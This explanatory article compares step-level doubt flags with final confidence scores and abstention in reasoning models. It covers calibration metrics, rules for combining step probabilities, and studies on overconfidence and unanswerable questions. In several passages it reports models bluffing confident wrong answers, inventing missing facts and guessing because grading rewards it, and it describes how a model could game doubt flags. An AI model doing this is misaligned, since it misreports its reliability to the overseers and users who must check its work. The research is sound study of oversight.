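# Stating Doubt Step by Step or Only at the End in Long Chains of Reasoning

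## What are the two ways for a reasoning model to state doubt?

A reasoning model is a language model that writes out its working before it replies. It breaks a hard question into steps, tries an approach, checks intermediate results and sometimes starts again. These written steps form a chain of reasoning, and any of them can be wrong. The model can state doubt at the particular step that looks weak, or it can finish and then state its doubt about the whole chain once, by giving a probability or refusing to answer. The choice matters to the overseer, the person or system that must accept, check or reject the work.

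### What the model writes, and who can read it

A reasoning model first writes a reasoning trace, the working text, which is full of false starts and second attempts. It then writes its solution, the argument it presents to the reader as finished work, which ends in an answer such as a number, a name, or a yes or no. The trace can run from a few hundred to tens of thousands of tokens (words or pieces of words), according to *Reasoning models*, OpenAI's guide for programmers.

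Most users of commercial models never see the raw reasoning. OpenAI withholds it and offers a summary on request, and Google's *Gemini thinking* describes a similar arrangement. According to Anthropic's Claude documentation, *Thinking*, no setting returns the raw trace. Users can request a summary written by a different model, and recent models such as Claude Fable 5.2 return no thinking text without such a request. By contrast, the Chinese company DeepSeek returns the chain of thought alongside the answer, as its *Thinking Mode* explains. OpenAI's gpt-oss, which anyone can download and run, writes its raw reasoning to a separate channel, as described in OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss*.

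The company that runs the model can therefore read a doubt that appears only in the trace, but a user sees it only if the summary includes it. To be useful to most readers, a doubt has to be stated in the written solution.

### One short solution and three statements of doubt

Suppose someone asks how many whole numbers divide 4094 exactly, and a model writes the following (invented) solution:

1. 4094 = 2 × 2047.
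2. 2047 = 2¹¹ − 1.
3. For the prime exponents 2, 3, 5 and 7, the numbers 2ᵖ − 1 are 3, 7, 31 and 127, which are all prime. Since 11 is prime too, 2047 is prime.
4. So 4094 is the product of two different primes, 2 and 2047.
5. A product of two different primes p and q has exactly four divisors: 1, p, q and pq.
6. The answer is 4.

Step 3 extends a pattern from four cases to a fifth without checking it, and the pattern fails there because 2047 is 23 × 89. So 4094 has three prime factors and eight divisors. Steps 1, 2 and 5 are correct, but steps 4 and 6 depend on step 3, so they fail too.

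With outcome-level abstention, the model declines to answer or withholds its result because the answer as a whole is too doubtful. In this example, it would write that it could not establish the number of divisors. The reader avoids a wrong answer but may also lose three sound steps. *Know Your Limits* (Wen, Yao and colleagues, 2024), a survey of research on abstention, uses the term more broadly and counts hedged or incomplete answers as partial abstention. It lists three reasons to abstain: the question may have no answer, the model's confidence may be too low, or a reply may conflict with human values such as safety. Only low confidence matters here, because a refusal to explain how to build a weapon, for example, does not express doubt about the answer.

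A final confidence score is a single stated probability that the whole answer is right, such as "4, with 60% confidence". It is closely related to abstention, since a designer can have the system withhold every answer that scores below a threshold, such as 70%. The model can also give a score before the working. *CALIBER* (Finlay, Kurien and colleagues, 2026) treats this early score as a different quantity, because it estimates whether the model is likely to solve the question, whereas a score after the answer estimates whether that particular answer is right.

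A step-level flag is a statement that a particular inference is doubtful or unproved. At step 3 the model would add something like "I have not checked 2047 itself." The reader then knows to try dividing 2047 by the odd primes in turn, and the eighth, 23, divides it exactly. A reader given only "60%" could not tell whether the problem was in the arithmetic, the rule about divisors or the pattern of primes. But the flag gives no probability that 4 is right, so a reader with no time to check has to guess how serious the doubt is.

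Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly*, trained language models to state doubt on factual questions in two ways, with a confidence score after the answer or with a marker reading "uncertain" at risky points in the reasoning. They argue that the two are not interchangeable. Often a single step is weak while the others are reliable, and one score for the whole chain can't show which step it is. The score also comes after the answer is final, whereas a marker partway through leaves time to look up a fact. Their training raised the share of wrong answers that came with a marker from 38% to 59%, but this figure doesn't show whether the marker was on the step that was at fault.

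The form in which a model states doubt affects how much doubt it expresses, even when the evidence stays the same. In *Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence*, Mazzaccara, Bertolazzi and Bernardi (2026) gave a small model, Qwen3-4B, puzzles about a pencil in one of three boxes. When the story rules out only one box, nobody can be sure which of the other two holds the pencil. The model was wrongly certain in 14% of such puzzles when it completed a sentence and could write "might", in 27% when it could answer "I don't know", and in 80% when it had to give a score from 1 to 5. The 80% probably exaggerates the problem for larger models, because Qwen3-4B had its reasoning mode switched off and gave the score without first writing an answer. Still, the gap is too wide to treat a hedge, a refusal and a score as interchangeable measures of doubt.

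### Internal, written and assigned doubt

The word "confidence" covers three different things in this field, and many disagreements come from mixing them up.

Internal doubt is uncertainty in the model's own computation, which researchers can only estimate. One method is to cut the chain just before a step and have the model write the continuation again, perhaps ten times. If six of ten continuations after step 2 above call 2047 prime and the other four stop to factor it, the estimated internal confidence in step 3 is 0.6. Gani, Meskin and colleagues (2026) use this method and two others in *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models*. One of the others is based on the probabilities the model gives to each token, and the other uses its hidden states, which are the network's intermediate activity.

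Written doubt is what the words convey. Step 3 as it stands conveys none. Gani and colleagues had a second model rate the wording of each step for decisiveness on a scale from 0 to 1, and they score the faithfulness of a step as

F = 1 − |D − C|,

where D is the decisiveness of the wording and C the estimate of internal confidence. If step 3 has D = 0.95 and C = 0.6, then F = 0.65. A step can score a perfect 1 and still be false, because F compares the wording with the model's computation and leaves the facts out.

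Assigned doubt comes from outside the model, when a person, another program or a statistical method scores a step. Process reward models, which are trained to score single steps, assign doubt this way. So does the method in *Diagnosing Multi-step Reasoning Failures in Black-box LLMs via Stepwise Confidence Attribution* (2026), which gives high scores to steps that agree with the common logic of valid solutions. In that paper, "confidence" means how far a step contributes to a correct answer, not how certain the model is. An outside checker could give step 3 a score of 0.1 even though the model expressed no doubt about it.

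Experiments show that the doubt a model writes can differ greatly from its internal doubt. Gani and colleagues compared an ordinary version of Llama 3.1 8B with one given extra training on long reasoning traces. On graduate-level science questions, the decisiveness of the wording fell from 0.80 to 0.46, while internal confidence rose slightly by both estimates, from 0.84 to 0.89 by one of them. The retrained model wrote many more hesitations and self-corrections, but these did not reflect lower internal confidence. These results depend on how researchers estimate internal confidence. Across the study, its step-by-step correlation with wording ranged from 0.16 to 0.45 by different estimates. Long traces also lack clear boundaries between steps, so researchers must first decide what counts as a step.

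Mazzaccara and colleagues found twenty internal features (patterns of activity that researchers can turn up or down) that push a small model towards uncertain wording. They turned these features up on puzzles where the model had been too certain. This made 32 of 34 overconfident sentences properly hedged and turned 30 of 82 overconfident answers in the "I don't know" format into abstentions, but it changed only one of 241 overconfident numerical scores. In this model, then, internal doubt could affect the wording but had almost no effect on the score.

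Asking a model to state its doubts may not be enough to close the gap. *SelfReflect* (Kirchhof et al., 2026) found that modern language models could not reveal what they were uncertain about, either through reasoning or after extra training. They did summarize their uncertainty faithfully when they were shown several of their own sampled answers. This is compatible with Guo and colleagues' success in training a confidence score, since a probability of being right is much simpler to report than the set of answers a model might have given.

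### How to measure stated doubt

A model is well calibrated when its stated confidence matches how often it is right. For example, about 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence should be correct.

Two hypothetical models answer the same 100 questions, and each gets 65 right. Model A assigns 90% confidence to 60 of its answers, 45 of which are right, and 50% to the other 40, 20 of which are right. It is overconfident in the first group, where 75% are right, and perfectly calibrated in the second. Model B assigns 65% to every answer. The usual summary is the expected calibration error, the average gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy, weighted by group size. It is 0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.09 for model A and zero for model B. Yet model B's scores are useless for finding its 35 wrong answers, because they are all the same. Finlay and colleagues warn against relying on calibration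 error alone for this reason.

The Brier score is the squared gap between the stated probability and the result, averaged over all answers:

Brier = average of (p − c)²,

with p the stated probability and c equal to 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower is better. At 90% confidence a right answer costs 0.01 and a wrong one 0.81, so confident errors weigh heavily.

AUC-ROC, or AUROC, measures how well a score ranks right answers above wrong ones. It is the chance that a randomly picked right answer scores higher than a randomly picked wrong one, with ties counting half. Perfect ranking gives 1 and random scoring gives 0.5.

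| Measure | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Expected calibration error (lower is better) | 0.09 | 0 |
| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.226 | 0.228 |
| AUC-ROC (higher is better) | 0.63 | 0.50 |

The Brier score barely separates the two models, because model A's better ranking and its overconfidence nearly cancel out.

Coverage is the share of questions that a model answers instead of abstaining. If model A withholds its 50% answers, its coverage drops to 60% and its accuracy on the remaining questions rises from 65% to 75%. Model B can't do this because any threshold keeps all its answers or none. *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) traces the idea of abstaining to Chow's 1970 work on when a classifier should reject a case, and to El-Yaniv and Wiener's 2010 work on the trade-off between coverage and the risk of error.

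In the experiment by Guo and colleagues, training lowered the Brier score from 0.504 to 0.166 (lower is better) while accuracy stayed near 35%. Writing "50%" beside every answer would score 0.25, and writing the model's average accuracy would score 0.23, so the trained model's confidence estimates carried information about individual answers. Methods that estimate confidence from a model's internal representations do not yet do well at both separating right answers from wrong ones and matching confidence to accuracy. *How Reliable are Confidence Estimators for Large Reasoning Models?* (2026) tested more than ten such methods on 347,496 traces from six models. The best AUC-ROC, which measures how well a method separates right from wrong answers, was 0.672. The best calibration error was 0.148, and a different method achieved it.

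All these measures use one verdict per answer. Step-level flags also need a test of localisation, which checks whether the faulty step is flagged and how many sound steps are flagged too. A model that flagged all six steps of the divisor problem would catch the error in step 3, but its flags wouldn't help a reader find it.

### Why long reasoning makes the choice pressing

An overseer can check six steps in a few minutes and hardly needs the model's help, but reasoning models write much longer chains. In the comparison by Gani and colleagues, ordinary models wrote a median of about 800 to 1,300 tokens per question, and the versions with reasoning training wrote 7,300 to 9,900. At fifty tokens a step, the highest median is about 200 steps. Nobody reads 200 steps with equal care, especially when hundreds of such solutions are waiting, so the overseer has to choose which solutions to open and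 where in each to look.

A final confidence score helps an overseer choose which solution to open, and a step-level flag helps them find where to look in it. One question is whether an overseer with limited time learns more from the score or from the flags, which depends partly on how doubts about single steps add up over a long argument. The other is which form is harder to game, where gaming means doing better on a measure of honesty or quality without becoming more honest or more correct. Model B already games calibration error by repeating one number. A model could game flags by scattering them over harmless steps, or by flagging so many steps that at least one flag is bound to mark a real error. Developers who train models on such measures have to expect these tactics, because training rewards whatever raises the score.

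## How does doubt about single steps add up to doubt about the answer?

An argument can be doubtful even when every step looks safe. If each of twenty steps has a 98% chance of being right, the chance that all twenty are right is only about 67%. Multiplying the chances this way is valid only under certain conditions. Even when it is valid, the result doesn't show which steps are most doubtful, which determines how much an overseer can gain by checking a given step.

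### Rules for combining the steps

Let p₁ be the probability that step 1 is right, p₂ the probability that step 2 is right if step 1 is, p₃ the probability that step 3 is right if steps 1 and 2 are, and so on. Then

P(all n steps right) = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ.

This product rule is exact whether or not the errors are independent, but each probability has to be conditional on the earlier steps being right. Suppose a model working on the divisor problem is 60% sure that 2047 is prime (step 3). Step 4, which calls 4094 the product of two primes, and step 6, which gives the answer as 4, are also only 60% likely to be true. But both are certain if step 3 is right, so the correct product is 0.6 × 1 × 1 = 0.6. Multiplying the three unconditional probabilities would count the same doubt three times and give 0.216.

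Often an overseer has only the unconditional figures and doesn't know how the errors are related. They can still put limits on the result. Write eᵢ for the probability that step i is wrong. The chance of at least one error is at most the sum of these, since the sum counts a case with two errors twice. So

P(all n steps right) ≥ 1 − (e₁ + e₂ + … + eₙ).

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic and Probability* (2013) credits the logical version of this result to Suppes, who showed in 1966 that the uncertainty of a valid argument's conclusion can't exceed the sum of its premises' uncertainties. We can't lower this limit without knowing more about the errors, because if the premises are consistent and the argument needs all of them, some pattern of errors makes the conclusion's uncertainty equal to the sum.

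There is also an upper limit. The steps can't all be right more often than the least reliable one is, so

P(all n steps right) ≤ the smallest of the single-step probabilities.

The chain reaches this limit when the other steps go wrong only in cases where the weakest step is wrong too.

### Two chains with the same final score

Chain A has twenty steps, each with a 0.98 probability of being right. Chain B has nineteen steps at 0.999 and one at 0.68. If the errors are independent, the probability that every step is right is about 0.67 for both chains.

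| | Chain A | Chain B |
|---|---|---|
| Product of all steps | 0.668 | 0.667 |
| Lower limit (one minus the summed errors) | 0.600 | 0.661 |
| Upper limit (weakest step) | 0.980 | 0.680 |
| Product after confirming one step | 0.681 (any step) | 0.981 (the weak step) |
| If the chain has an error, chance that this step is wrong | 6% (any step) | 96% (the weak step) |

A final confidence score of 67% would be correct for both chains, but they call for different responses. Confirming a step raises its probability to 1, which divides the whole chain's probability by the step's old probability. Confirming B's weak step therefore raises the chain's probability to 98%, while confirming one step in A raises it only to 68%. An overseer would have to confirm fifteen of A's steps to get past 90%.

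A failed check is also useful because it locates the error. If B contains an error, a single check will nearly always find it, so step-level flags are most useful in chains like B. In A, there is no more reason to flag one step than another, so a list of twenty small doubts adds little to the final score. In much longer chains like A, a reader may never find the error.

In *CoTs as Tractable Probabilistic Programs*, Richardson, Feng and colleagues turn a written chain into a small program that does such calculations automatically. One example asks whether the members of the band The Police could perform lawful arrests. The three steps are that the members were musicians, that only law enforcement officers perform lawful arrests, and that the answer is therefore no. The language model's likelihoods for these steps were 0.86, 0.96 and 0.53, which multiply to 0.44. The program also calculates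 what the product would be if a single step were certain: 0.51 for the first, 0.46 for the second and 0.83 for the third. The last step is therefore the one to check, since removing its doubt would raise the product most.

However, the model's stated confidence in the same steps was 0.7, 0.9 and 0.8, and by those figures the reader should check the first step. A likelihood measures how probable the model found a particular wording, so it can be low for a true sentence that has many paraphrases, and stated confidence has its own faults. The arithmetic can't correct the faults in either measure, so an overseer who relies on a poor one may check the wrong step.

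### Where the arithmetic fails

Errors in different steps often share a cause. Suppose a model has a 2% chance of misreading the question, which would make every step of chain A wrong, and that otherwise every step is right. Each step is then right 98% of the time, and so is the whole chain, although multiplying the twenty figures gives 67%. If each step is still right 98% of the time but no two are ever wrong together, the whole chain is right only 60% of the time. In chain B, one step accounts for nearly all the doubt, so the result stays between 66% and 68% however the errors are related.

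Reasoning traces also contain steps that the answer doesn't use. A model may try an approach, drop it and start again, and doubt about the dropped part shouldn't lower confidence in the answer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a refined version of the lower limit that weights each premise's uncertainty. A premise has weight 1 if the conclusion needs it and weight 0 if it is irrelevant. If the conclusion needs at least one of two premises, each has weight 1/2. In the encyclopedia's example, four premises p, q, r and s have uncertainties of 1/11, 2/11, 2/11 and 4/11, and the conclusion is that p is true and so is at least one of q and r. Adding the four uncertainties gives the conclusion a maximum uncertainty of 9/11. The weights remove s and halve q and r, which reduces the maximum to 3/11.

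Self-correction is harder to handle. A model might write that 2047 is prime, then test more divisors and find that it equals 23 × 89. The early step is certainly wrong, so multiplying the probabilities that each step in the trace is correct gives zero, even if the corrected answer is sound. The calculation has to leave out the replaced step, which requires working out which later steps still rely on it. This problem mostly affects traces, since written solutions usually omit false starts.

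A second argument for a conclusion makes the conclusion more likely, even though it adds steps. If two independent arguments each have a 67% chance of being sound, the chance that at least one is sound is 1 − 0.33² = 0.89. Treating them as one long chain would give 0.67² = 0.45. The gain is smaller when the arguments share a doubtful step. If both rely on the weak step of chain B, the chance that at least one is sound can't exceed 68%.

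The product also depends on how finely a model divides its work. If it splits an inference with a likelihood of 0.98 into two smaller ones, each should score about 0.99 to keep the product the same, but likelihoods don't adjust in this way. Richardson and colleagues had a Llama model argue both sides of whether a sea kayak would fit into a normal car. The three steps for "no" had likelihoods of 0.839, 0.99 and 0.951, and the two steps for "yes" had 0.921 and 0.92. The average is slightly higher for "no", but the product is lower, at 0.79 compared with 0.85 for "yes", because "no" has one more factor below 1. One of their alternatives averages the steps' log-odds (the logarithm of p divided by 1 − p). This removes the penalty for length, but some penalty is justified because a longer argument has more places to go wrong.

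Finally, a wrong step can lead to a right answer. Suppose the model had written 2047 = 3 × 683. The step is false, because 3 × 683 is 2049. But 3 and 683 are both prime, so the model would take 4094 to be a product of three different primes and correctly conclude that it has eight divisors. If sound steps guarantee a right answer, then

P(answer right) = P(all steps right) + P(some step wrong) × P(answer right if some step is wrong).

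On a question with four options, a flawed chain might still reach the right option a quarter of the time, which would raise the chance that chain A's answer is right from 67% to 75%. Many tests of confidence scores check only the final answer, so a score can do well on them and still overstate the chance that the reasoning is sound.

### Models that carry doubt along the chain

For some purposes, the choice of rule makes little difference. Razghandi, Hosseini and Soleymani Baghshah (2025), in *CER*, had small language models solve each problem ten times. They combined the confidence in each attempt's intermediate results into one score, then chose the answer by a vote weighted by these scores. The product, the minimum and several weighted averages mostly led to similar accuracy. For Llama 3.1 8B on 500 problems from the maths test set MATH, the minimum gave 57.6% and their main weighted average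 58.2%, against 55.4% for an unweighted vote. Using only the confidence in the last result did worse, so doubt in the middle of a chain adds information to doubt at the end. However, a vote needs only a rough ranking of the attempts, while an overseer who wants to read the score as a probability needs a more careful model.

At the 2026 ICML conference on machine learning, Saravanakumar, Wesenie and colleagues, in *Probabilistic Chain-of-Thought*, proposed a hidden Markov model. Such a model describes a sequence of states that nobody can observe directly, where each state depends on the one before it and produces a visible signal. Here the hidden state is whether a step is right, and the signal is a confidence score for that step. In the simplest model of this kind, let f be the probability that the previous step is right, given the scores so far. Before the next score arrives, the probability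 that the next step is right is

a × f + b × (1 − f),

where a is the chance that a right step follows a right one and b the chance that a right step follows a wrong one. Bayes' rule then adjusts this for the new score:

new odds = old odds × P(this score if the step is right) / P(this score if the step is wrong).

In an invented example, a is 0.98, b is 0.1, the first step starts with a 0.95 probability of being right, and 90% of right steps and 30% of wrong ones score "high". If three steps score high, low and high, the probability for step 2 drops to 0.80. Step 3 then reaches only 0.92, whereas it would have reached 0.99 if step 2 had also scored high. A second pass runs backwards through the chain to give the final probability for every step, and the high score at step 3 raises step 2 from 0.80 to 0.91.

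On MATH and on GSM8K, a set of easier word problems, the method of Saravanakumar and colleagues cut calibration error by 76% compared with the best simple rule. Using the probabilities to decide when the model should reconsider also raised accuracy by 14.7 percentage points, but it doubled the token budget, and some of the gain may come from the extra tokens. They also describe "sequential contamination", in which one early error lowers the probability of every later step. In the divisor problem, this is right for steps 4 and 6, which depend on step 3, but not for step 5, a general rule about primes that holds whether or not 2047 is prime. A model that passes doubt only from each step to the next can't distinguish steps that depend on the error from steps that don't.

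Kim, Falet and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Veracity Inference for Identifying Errors in Stepwise Reasoning*, also give each step a hidden true-or-false variable, but they search over combinations of values for the whole chain. A chain of twenty steps has about a million combinations, so the method needs a search algorithm.

Mao and Venkat (2026), in *Recurrent Confidence Chain*, use a running average instead. They first compute a confidence qᵢ for each step from the probabilities of its tokens, keeping only tokens with a strong link to the previous step. They then update a running total,

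pᵢ = δ × qᵢ + (1 − δ) × pᵢ₋₁,

starting from p₁ = q₁, and take the last value as the confidence in the answer. The constant δ sets how much the newest step counts, and values between 0.2 and 0.6 usually worked best. They tested the method on maths questions from the Gaokao, China's college entrance exam, and on CLadder, a set of questions about cause and effect. The table gives calibration errors.

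| Method | Qwen3-8B, Gaokao | Qwen3-8B, CLadder | Gemma3-12B, Gaokao | Gemma3-12B, CLadder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average token probability | 0.140 | 0.126 | 0.143 | 0.113 |
| Best competing method | 0.101 | 0.064 | 0.095 | 0.101 |
| Recurrent Confidence Chain | 0.036 | 0.051 | 0.051 | 0.110 |

The method wins three of the four comparisons. Mao and Venkat designed it to keep confident later steps from hiding early doubt, but the formula does this only weakly, because the weight of a step shrinks by a factor of 1 − δ with every step that follows. Suppose the weak step of chain B comes tenth and δ is 0.4. The final value is then 0.998, higher than the 0.98 for chain A, although both chains have a 67% chance of being free of errors. If the weak step comes last, the value is 0.87. The good calibration shows that the average is close to the model's accuracy on these tests, but the method could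 still miss a weak step in the middle of a chain.

Another approach looks at the shape of the whole sequence of step confidences. It uses signal temporal logic, a formal language for stating how a quantity should behave over time. Mao, Bisliouk and colleagues (2025), in *Temporalizing Confidence*, wrote three such conditions. Confidence should at some point rise above a threshold τ, it should never drop sharply, and it should never change much between neighbouring steps. Each condition gives a score for how comfortably the sequence meets it. In simple form, with cₜ as the confidence at step t, the scores are

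- eventually confident: the largest value of cₜ − τ
- always stable: the smallest value of cₜ − cₜ₋₁ + ε
- locally smooth: the smallest value of δ − |cₜ − cₜ₋₁|

where ε and δ are small allowances and negative scores count as zero. Chain B easily passes the "eventually confident" test, because one good step is enough. It fails the other two at the weak step, unless the allowances are very generous.

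They tested these scores with the model Qwen-7B on 1,296 Gaokao items, made from 432 questions and two rewordings of each. For confidence based on token probabilities, a single score for the answer had a calibration error of 0.324, and averaging over the steps reduced it to 0.141. The lowest error, 0.107, came from capping each step's confidence just above the lowest earlier value and then averaging, a method that is close to the weakest-step rule and uses no temporal logic. Temporal logic did better when the model rated its own confidence, reducing the error from 0.692 to 0.076. But histogram binning, a standard correction that also needs labelled examples, reached 0.095, and the difference is smaller than the variation between runs. The best Brier score for self-rated confidence was 0.234, hardly better than the 0.25 for a constant 50%.

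Mao, Venkat and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence over Time*, let a program find the conditions by comparing right and wrong responses. A formula then converts the score ρ for a condition into a probability,

P = 1 / (1 + e^−(αρ + β)),

where α and β are fitted numbers, and a small neural network adjusts the settings to each question. They tested three models on Gaokao maths, CLadder, science questions (SciQ) and a mixed set of hard tasks (BIG-Bench Hard). With Qwen3-8B on CLadder, the calibration error was 0.035, against 0.200 for the average token probability. On Gaokao maths it was 0.109, worse than the 0.091 that came from simply checking how often repeated attempts agree.

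The conditions that marked wrong reasoning were much more alike across tasks than those that marked right reasoning. When Mao and colleagues applied conditions from BIG-Bench Hard to CLadder with Qwen3-8B, the calibration error was 0.258 using both kinds and 0.084 using only those that marked wrong reasoning. Wrong reasoning may therefore have a recognisable pattern of confidence even on unfamiliar questions, but the pattern is a weak guide to which answers are wrong. In a test of different numbers of conditions, the best AUC-ROC was 0.617, where 0.5 is random. With Gemma-3-12B on the science questions, the method was about as well calibrated as agreement between repeated attempts, but its Brier score was worse, at 0.245 against 0.049.

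## How reliable are refusals to answer and confidence scores given at the end?

A system that withholds doubtful answers needs a confidence cutoff, and the right cutoff depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. It also needs accurate confidence scores, because an overconfident model's scores will be above any cutoff too often.

### When it pays to answer

Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses L points and abstaining scores 0. If the model's answer has a probability p of being right, the expected score for giving it is

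p × 1 − (1 − p) × L.

This is above zero when p + pL is greater than L, so the model should answer only if

p > L / (1 + L).

When L = 0, the threshold is zero, so any guess is worth making. The threshold rises to 50% when L = 1 and 75% when L = 3. A designer who wants a particular threshold t can set L = t / (1 − t).

Model A from the earlier example got 45 of 60 answers right at 90% confidence and 20 of 40 right at 50% confidence.

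| Loss for a wrong answer | Threshold | Score if A answers everything | Score if A withholds its 50% answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 65 | 45 |
| 1 | 50% | 30 | 30 |
| 3 | 75% | −40 | 0 |

Abstaining lowers the model's score by 20 points when wrong answers carry no penalty. When each wrong answer loses 3 points (L = 3), abstaining raises the score by 40 points, but only to zero. The answers the model gives with 90% confidence would earn 0.9 − 0.1 × 3 = 0.6 points each, or 36 in total, if that confidence were accurate. They earn zero in total because only 75% of them are right.

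Most tests of language models set L to zero. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) examines ten popular tests and finds that nine give no credit for "I don't know". It proves that abstaining is never the best response under such grading, whatever the model believes about the answer. For example, a random guess at someone's birthday has a 1 in 365 chance of earning a point. If two models have the same knowledge, the one that guesses will score higher than the one that admits ignorance, so developers who select and train models by these scores will favour guessing.

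Asking the model to hold back may not be enough to undo this. In May 2025, Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to respond only if it knew. It gave three different wrong dates in three attempts. They propose that the main tests state, in the instructions for each question, the confidence threshold for answering and the penalty for a wrong answer. (They give the penalty for a 75% threshold as 2, but their formula makes it 3.) If the penalty is unstated, its size determines whether a cautious or a bold model scores better. If it is stated, a single model can adjust to each threshold and do best on all of them.

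This argument about incentives doesn't show how much of the guessing comes from the grading. Kalai and colleagues also argue that some errors arise earlier, when a model learns to imitate text containing facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays.

### Confidence before and after reasoning

A model can apply the threshold before it starts reasoning or after it has an answer. Suppose it tries the same question eight times and gets it right five times. Before any reasoning, nothing distinguishes the eight attempts, so the best confidence score for each is 5/8, or 0.625. After the reasoning, the ideal score is 1 for the five right answers and 0 for the three wrong ones.

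Giving 0.625 to every attempt produces a Brier score of 0.234. No early score can do better on this question, whereas a perfect late score would reach zero. The early score is still useful for deciding whether to pass a question to a stronger model before using thousands of tokens on it, but it can't show which of the eight answers to release.

Finlay and colleagues' method, CALIBER, has a model give both scores and trains each against its own target. On a set of maths problems, this cut a 7-billion-parameter model's calibration error by 52.5% compared with the best single-score method. The model's accuracy stayed within 2.1 percentage points of the best.

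The difference between the two scores can also show how the reasoning affected confidence. A fall from 80% to 40% means that something in the reasoning made the answer seem less likely to be correct.

### Why more reasoning can raise confidence in wrong answers

A confidence score given at the end draws on more information than an early one, but the reasoning itself can be misleading. In *Reasoning about Uncertainty* (EACL 2026), Mei, Zhang and colleagues asked four reasoning models from late 2024 and early 2025 for a numerical confidence in their answers to five sets of questions. The models often gave more than 85% even when they were wrong.

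The models were well calibrated on easy tests and poorly calibrated on hard ones, as they would be if their confidence barely changed between tests. A model that always writes "90%" has a calibration error of 0.05 on a test where it gets 95% right, and 0.50 on a test where it gets 40% right. The correlation between accuracy and calibration error across the tests was −1 for Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking. The correlation was weakest for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, at −0.69, so its confidence adjusted somewhat better to hard questions. Good calibration on an easy test is therefore poor evidence that a model's confidence scores will be reliable on research problems.

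Mei and colleagues then varied the amount of reasoning for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and OpenAI's o3-mini. On average, more reasoning improved both accuracy and calibration. On graduate-level science questions, for example, accuracy rose by 10.8% and calibration error fell by 5.5%. But on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, accuracy rose only slightly and calibration error rose much more. Confidence in wrong answers also increased with more reasoning.

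Average calibration can improve while confidence in wrong answers rises. Suppose a model first gets 50 of 100 questions right and gives 80% confidence every time. With more reasoning, it gets 70 right and gives 90% confidence every time. Its calibration error drops from 0.30 to 0.20, but its confidence in the remaining wrong answers rises by ten percentage points. An overseer who looks only at the average would think the scores had become safer to use, although the wrong answers are now harder to spot.

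Mei and colleagues suggest that longer reasoning reinforces a mistaken line of thought. That fits the result on SimpleQA, since extra reasoning can correct a calculation, but when the model never learned a date, it can only add text in support of a guess.

They also had a new session, with no memory of the first, read the reasoning trace and state a confidence in the answer without changing the answer. In one example, the question was when the artist Jasper Johns commissioned a "splash piece" from the sculptor Richard Serra. The first session answered 1961 with 75% confidence. The second noted that the reasoning relied on "inexact biographical guesses" and lowered the confidence to 20%. The right answer is 1969. A reader who saw the criticism as well as the number would know to look up the date.

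A neutral request to reconsider the confidence made average calibration slightly worse, while asking the model to find flaws improved it, especially on SimpleQA. On StrategyQA, an easier set of questions, the strictest version of the request made calibration worse, perhaps because it lowered confidence in correct answers. Calibration improved for o3-mini and DeepSeek R1, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet became more overconfident. So a developer can't assume that a second reading will help without testing it on the model they use.

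### Questions that have no answer

Sometimes the only correct response is to abstain. For example, a model can't work out a dog's dose of a drug at 5 milligrams per kilogram without the dog's weight, no matter how long it reasons. In *AbstentionBench*, Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) tested 20 models on more than 35,000 unanswerable questions from 20 datasets. Some questions rest on a false premise, some ask about something nobody knows, and others leave out a necessary fact. To make maths problems unanswerable, the researchers deleted everything before the final question. They mainly measured how often models abstained on the unanswerable questions, and counted a clear caveat as abstaining. A small language model marked the responses and agreed with human markers 88% of the time.

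Making models larger hardly improved their abstention, and training them to reason made it worse. Kirichenko and colleagues compared two reasoning models with the ordinary models they were built from. The reasoning models abstained 24% less on average, and they did worse even on maths and science, which they had been trained on. They often invented information missing from the question. When the researchers gave one of them, s1.1, a longer reasoning budget, its accuracy on answerable questions rose, but its abstention stayed flat on one set of maths problems and fell on another. OpenAI's o1 gave mixed results in a similar test.

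Tülu 3, a family of open models, includes a released copy from each stage of training. Abstention dropped after the stage that rewarded the model for verifiably correct answers, which supports the explanation from incentives. Such a reward resembles a test with L = 0 because it gives no credit for a justified refusal.

The models' reasoning traces contained more expressions of doubt than their replies, but the replies still gave definite answers. *AbstentionBench* also shows why an overseer can't just count the doubts in the trace. When the marker read the trace as well as the reply, it wrongly marked more responses to answerable questions as abstentions. This error was especially common with s1.1, whose developers trained it to write "Wait" and criticise its own work at length.

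Other evidence suggests that the models often detect the problem but fail to report it. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) found that reasoning models internally represented whether a problem was solvable, even when they didn't abstain. Kirichenko and colleagues increased abstention with a system prompt (standing instructions to the model) that described when not to answer. They doubt that this fixes the underlying weakness in reasoning about uncertainty, but the result shows that part of the failure is easy to correct.

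These models date from 2024 and early 2025, so the exact rates are outdated. Most of the questions also test whether a model notices a defect in the question, which is easier to define than a mistake in a long proof. A model could be good at noticing one and poor at noticing the other.

### A system that withholds its failures

Aletheia, a mathematics agent from Google DeepMind, often returns no answer. It has three parts, all built on the company's Gemini models. A generator writes a solution, a verifier checks it and a reviser tries to repair it. The cycle repeats until the verifier approves a solution. If the system reaches its limit on attempts first, it returns nothing.

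In *Towards Autonomous Mathematics Research*, Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026) observed that a model could find flaws it had missed if it checked the finished solution separately from the working that produced it. This separate check resembles the second reading that Mei and colleagues tested. Feng, Trinh and colleagues suggest two possible reasons why it helps. Training may encourage models to bluff, or a long trace may give misleading support to a wrong solution.

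On FutureMath Basic, an internal set of doctoral-level exercises, Aletheia answered fewer than 60% of the problems and got more than 82% of those right. It answered 29 of 30 olympiad-level problems, with 96% accuracy. Feng and colleagues suspect that many mathematicians would accept fewer solutions in return for more reliable ones, because experts have little time to check them.

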